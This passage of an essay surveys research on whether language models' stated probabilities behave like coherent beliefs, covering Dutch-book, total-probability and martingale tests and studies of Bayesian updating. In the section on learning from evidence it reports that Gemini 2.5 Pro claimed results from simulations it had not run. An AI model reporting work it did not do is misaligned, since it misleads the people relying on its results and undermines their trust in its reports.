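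In their last experiment, they had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which passage came before. The parameters were the same throughout, so if these numbers measure credences, the parameters alone do not fix them, as Keeling and Street assumed. The credence would belong to the model together with the text it has processed so far, and two copies of one model could have different credences about the same patient after writing different reasoning.

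## Whether language models' probabilities behave like one set of beliefs

If a language model's credences depend on the text it has processed, we can give it the same text many times, end each copy with a different question, and check whether its answers are coherent. Several research groups ran tests like this in 2026. Others tested whether a model's probabilities change as they should when new evidence arrives.

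### Dutch books against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date. They showed each model the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, in units of its standard deviation (a measure of how much the stock usually moves in a day). They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers.

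A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar therefore measured incoherence by the largest profit a bookie could guarantee per dollar staked. In one badly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last event happens exactly when one of the other two does, so its probability should have been the sum of theirs, 0.7833.

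Suppose the bookie splits a dollar's stake into three tickets that each pay 33.3 cents. The bookie buys the first two at the model's prices, for 13.3 and 12.8 cents, and sells the model the third for 27.2 cents. The bookie keeps the 1.1 cent difference whatever the return is. If the return is between −1 and 1, the bookie collects 33.3 cents on one ticket and pays out 33.3 cents on another. Otherwise, no ticket pays.

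The profit also equals the smallest margin within which we can adjust every answer to make the set coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 gives a coherent set of 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. By the same measure, a person with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain is 0.1 away from coherence.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its average score was 0.002, about the same as credences of 0.502 in rain and 0.502 in no rain. Rounding could not explain even this small score. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, about the same as credences of 0.7 in each.

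The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. The worst average squared error was 0.216 and the best was 0.197, a difference of about 10%, whereas the worst coherence score was almost 100 times the best. The more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But Andrews and Sarkar warn that a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, like the cee-lo optimist.

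The researchers then varied GPT-OSS-120B's prompts by adding a remark from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these remarks made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst increased the bookie's profit roughly tenfold. In one of the two most damaging remarks, the person mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such a remark could produce a Dutch book by pulling every answer towards 70%, because the probabilities that an event will and won't happen would then add up to more than 1.

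Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, because the model gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time. Incoherence also increased when the questions were more closely connected, even with the same number of questions. But it almost disappeared when a single prompt covered all 14 events.

Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs in any meaningful sense. They tested only one kind of question, and they used the varied prompts with only one model.

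### Adding up over hidden causes

Another test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a newspaper reports that a textile factory will not close this year, and we don't know whether the newspaper is careful or careless. If the probability that it is careful is 0.258, and the factory closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, then the probability that the factory closes must be

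0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

People can therefore estimate the answer directly or calculate it by summing over the hidden possibilities. The two results must agree if the probabilities are coherent.

This agreement is central to Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero. They want to build a system that doesn't pursue goals and only estimates how likely statements are. Its Predictor would approximate the Bayesian posterior for both hidden explanations and observable events, and its Explainer would propose possible explanations. The system could answer a question directly or average the Predictor's answers over the explanations.

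The Predictor's training penalty is lowest only when its output equals the posterior, and it penalises explanations whose probabilities don't fit together. A perfectly trained Predictor would therefore give the same answer directly as by averaging. Its designers expect that a real Predictor's direct answers may be incoherent, which is partly why they added the averaging. If the training worked, the output would by design be a coherent belief in the modelling sense.

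In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) checked whether seven current models already pass this test without such training. Each problem gave the model some records, such as the past reports of several newspapers or the inspection log of a faulty pump. Separate prompts then asked directly for the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden possibility, and the probability of the event given each possibility. Potash measured the gap between the model's direct answer and the sum calculated from its other answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

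A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question. Averaging over several wordings would remove a gap of this kind, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Persistent gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
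| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had substantial persistent gaps. The persistent figure gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average. DeepSeek's persistent gap exceeds its average because the model was almost exactly right on most problems and consistently wrong on a few. The persistent gaps for Grok and GLM were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

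On the simpler problems that stated every number, every model's average gap was below 0.06. On claims with several linked parts, the average gap was 0.38 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.23 for Grok 4.7 even when the problem stated every number, compared with 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When Potash described the evidence for such claims in words such as "usually", the average gap rose to 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models that wrote the most reasoning before answering were not the most coherent.

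Within every model, larger gaps also went with larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was below 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right. The gap is still useful because we can calculate it without knowing the truth, but we can't tell from it which answer to trust. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, its sum was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, compared with 28% for Claude Haiku.

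### The martingale test

Coherence also constrains how a person expects their credences to change. With D'Agostini's six boxes, the credence that the next ball is white starts at 1/2, rises to 11/15 after a white ball and falls to 4/15 after a black one. Since each colour has probability 1/2, the average of the two later credences is

1/2 × 11/15 + 1/2 × 4/15 = 1/2,

which is the credence the person started with. This is the law of total probability again, with the next piece of evidence in place of the hidden cause. Somebody who plans to update by conditionalisation must always expect their next credence, on average, to equal their present one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, so checking for it is the martingale test.

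Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much money a model could lose through a violation. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 today, but the probabilities it would give tomorrow, weighted by its own forecast of the evidence, average 0.6. A bookie who knows this can guarantee winning up to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the model's starting money. The result does not depend on how good the forecasts are, and a model can predict accurately for every input and still fail the test.

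In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found that language models violated the martingale property on artificial tasks, and concluded that such models were not Bayesian in general. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic questions, including forecasts of world events, contested opinions and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. Models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 reasoned step by step, and another model judged how strongly each step favoured the claim. If the martingale property holds, a model's starting probability should not predict which way that probability will move. In 51 of 54 set-ups, higher starting probabilities were followed by larger upward shifts, as if the reasoning tended to confirm the model's first answer. For opinions, the average effect was about 0.1 per step, so a claim that started at 0.9 moved 0.04 further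 up than one that started at 0.5.

We can't conclude from this alone that the models were incoherent. The test concerns how a person expects their own credences to change, whereas He and colleagues measured how the probabilities actually changed over many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to a group of claims of which 80% are true. Evidence will usually push those credences up, even if the forecaster conditionalises perfectly. The forecaster would be miscalibrated but still coherent. But if the models had only been too cautious at the start, the shifts should have improved their forecasts, and He and colleagues found that stronger effects went with worse forecasts. They also say they use "belief" loosely, to mean the confidence that a model's text expresses.

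Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers still in the text. Its next-token probabilities for the options shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the early shift disappeared when the text began with five answers that the model had given separately. The researchers also trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, which reduced the shift on all three sets of questions.

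Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief state that it takes a while to reach, but their accuracy results give a reason to doubt this. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when they used the frequencies of its repeated answers without a helpful start. The model's probabilities may have settled because it was continuing a list of its own guesses, as it would continue any other list. They would then be stable without being a better guide to what it believed about the question. The researchers also note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for passing the martingale test.

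### Learning from evidence

Models can also fail to learn from evidence about the question itself. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text. Correct evidence made both models more confident, as it should, but conflicting evidence did not reliably make them less confident. Evidence about a different question should have made no difference, but on science questions it lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.71. Both models are old, and later work has found much better updating under some conditions.

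In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models in invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated how likely each kind was and how likely each experimental result was for each kind, which together determined the correct posterior after every result. After a few experiments, models that had to answer immediately gave the right protein a probability more than 30 percentage points below what an ideal Bayesian program gave it. Models that could write out their reasoning first were almost exactly right, and their remaining mistakes were mostly in arithmetic.

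A harder version required simulating many cases on a computer, because no formula gave the posterior. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but reported results from simulations it had not run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal program.

Researchers can also train a model to update better. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights over five rounds. In each round the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers, so it can learn how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained one version of Google's Gemma 2 9B to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights the user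 preferred. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model was hardly better than chance (33%).

That comparison favours the model that learned to copy the ideal assistant, so what happened inside it is more interesting. Probes could recover the probabilities of the user's possible preferences from its activations. When the researchers inserted a different belief about the user into these activations, the model correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, averaged over cases where it should change and cases where it should not. The model trained on true preferences did so only 52% of the time, close to chance.

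The researchers also calculated exactly which recommendation was best given the beliefs that the probes had found. This raised the first model's agreement with the ideal assistant by only two percentage points, so its recommendations were about as good as its beliefs allowed. It raised the second model's agreement by nine points, so that model contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. Tsvilodub and colleagues still conclude that the first model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because it only partly uses its beliefs. But this is some of the best evidence that a language model can have an internal state that changes with evidence and guides its choices, at least for one narrow task after special training.

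Bayesian updating may not last through a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in the early rounds of games with hidden information, models' internal beliefs changed in a more Bayesian way than their stated beliefs, but the updating became less Bayesian as the games went on.

### No beliefs, inconsistent beliefs or many sets of beliefs

Language models may give incoherent answers because they have no beliefs and only produce numbers that are plausible in context. Their sensitivity to remarks about coffee fits this explanation well. But incoherence can't establish it, because people have beliefs and are often incoherent. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about social justice. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than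 that she was a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Linda can't be more likely to be both, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Coherent answers wouldn't establish that models have beliefs either. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues from David Hume's account of belief that someone can follow an inference within a supposition without believing its conclusion, so correct posterior predictions don't amount to belief. For example, a student who solves the invented-protein problem in an exam gets the right posterior but doesn't hold it as a credence, because the student knows the proteins don't exist. A model's correct answer likewise shows only that it can do the calculation.

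The tests are more informative about how well a single set of beliefs would fit a model's answers, which is what matters on David Lewis's view of credences. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is useful here because it gives the distance from a model's answers to the nearest coherent set. To make the answers coherent, we would usually have to change GPT-OSS-120B's by only about 0.002, but we would have to change some of Mistral Small 3.2's by about 0.2. When the change is that large, it is hard to say what the model's credence in the event is.

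Another possibility is that models have beliefs that are inconsistent in the way people's are. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater suggested in 2020 that people are incoherent because they estimate probabilities from a few imagined cases. Someone might imagine ten women like Linda, find one bank teller among them, and use the rule of succession to estimate a probability of 2/12, or 0.17. Imagining feminist bank tellers takes more effort, so they might stop after three cases, find none, and estimate 1/5, or 0.20. Each estimate is reasonable for its sample, but together they are incoherent because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

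Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models made similar errors. Potash's results only partly fit this pattern. On claims with several linked parts, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their other answers implied, as people do in the Linda problem. Gemini tended to give it a lower one. If the models had all learned the same error from people, they should have erred in the same direction. Potash thinks the errors more likely came from how each model was trained.

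A third explanation is that a model has a different set of beliefs for each role or context. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing coherence within a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear why a model's probabilities should agree across roles. A novelist can write a confident character and a nervous one without being inconsistent. Filbry and colleagues found that context had a large effect. They asked three models related questions about future events. For instance, a film should not be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, most sets of answers from almost every model were open to a Dutch book. When they asked them in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for a newer Google model, Gemma 4 31B.

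The improvement within one conversation is ambiguous, because the model can see its earlier answers. If it has already given rain a probability of 0.4, it can get the probability of no rain by subtraction, without using any belief about the weather. Potash's test avoids this problem, since the model sees the same records each time but never its other answers. In that test, the probabilities from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly always close to consistent with one another, so one set of probabilities for each context describes these two models fairly well.

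Explaining incoherent answers by a change of context works less well for GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar kept the role, the stock's history and the remark about coffee the same for all 14 questions, so only the question differed between sessions. The answers still became less coherent when they added the remark. If each question created its own context with its own beliefs, no set of answers could show that the model was incoherent, because a single credence is coherent whatever its value. We also couldn't predict the model's answers from its other answers, and prediction is most of what we use people's beliefs for.
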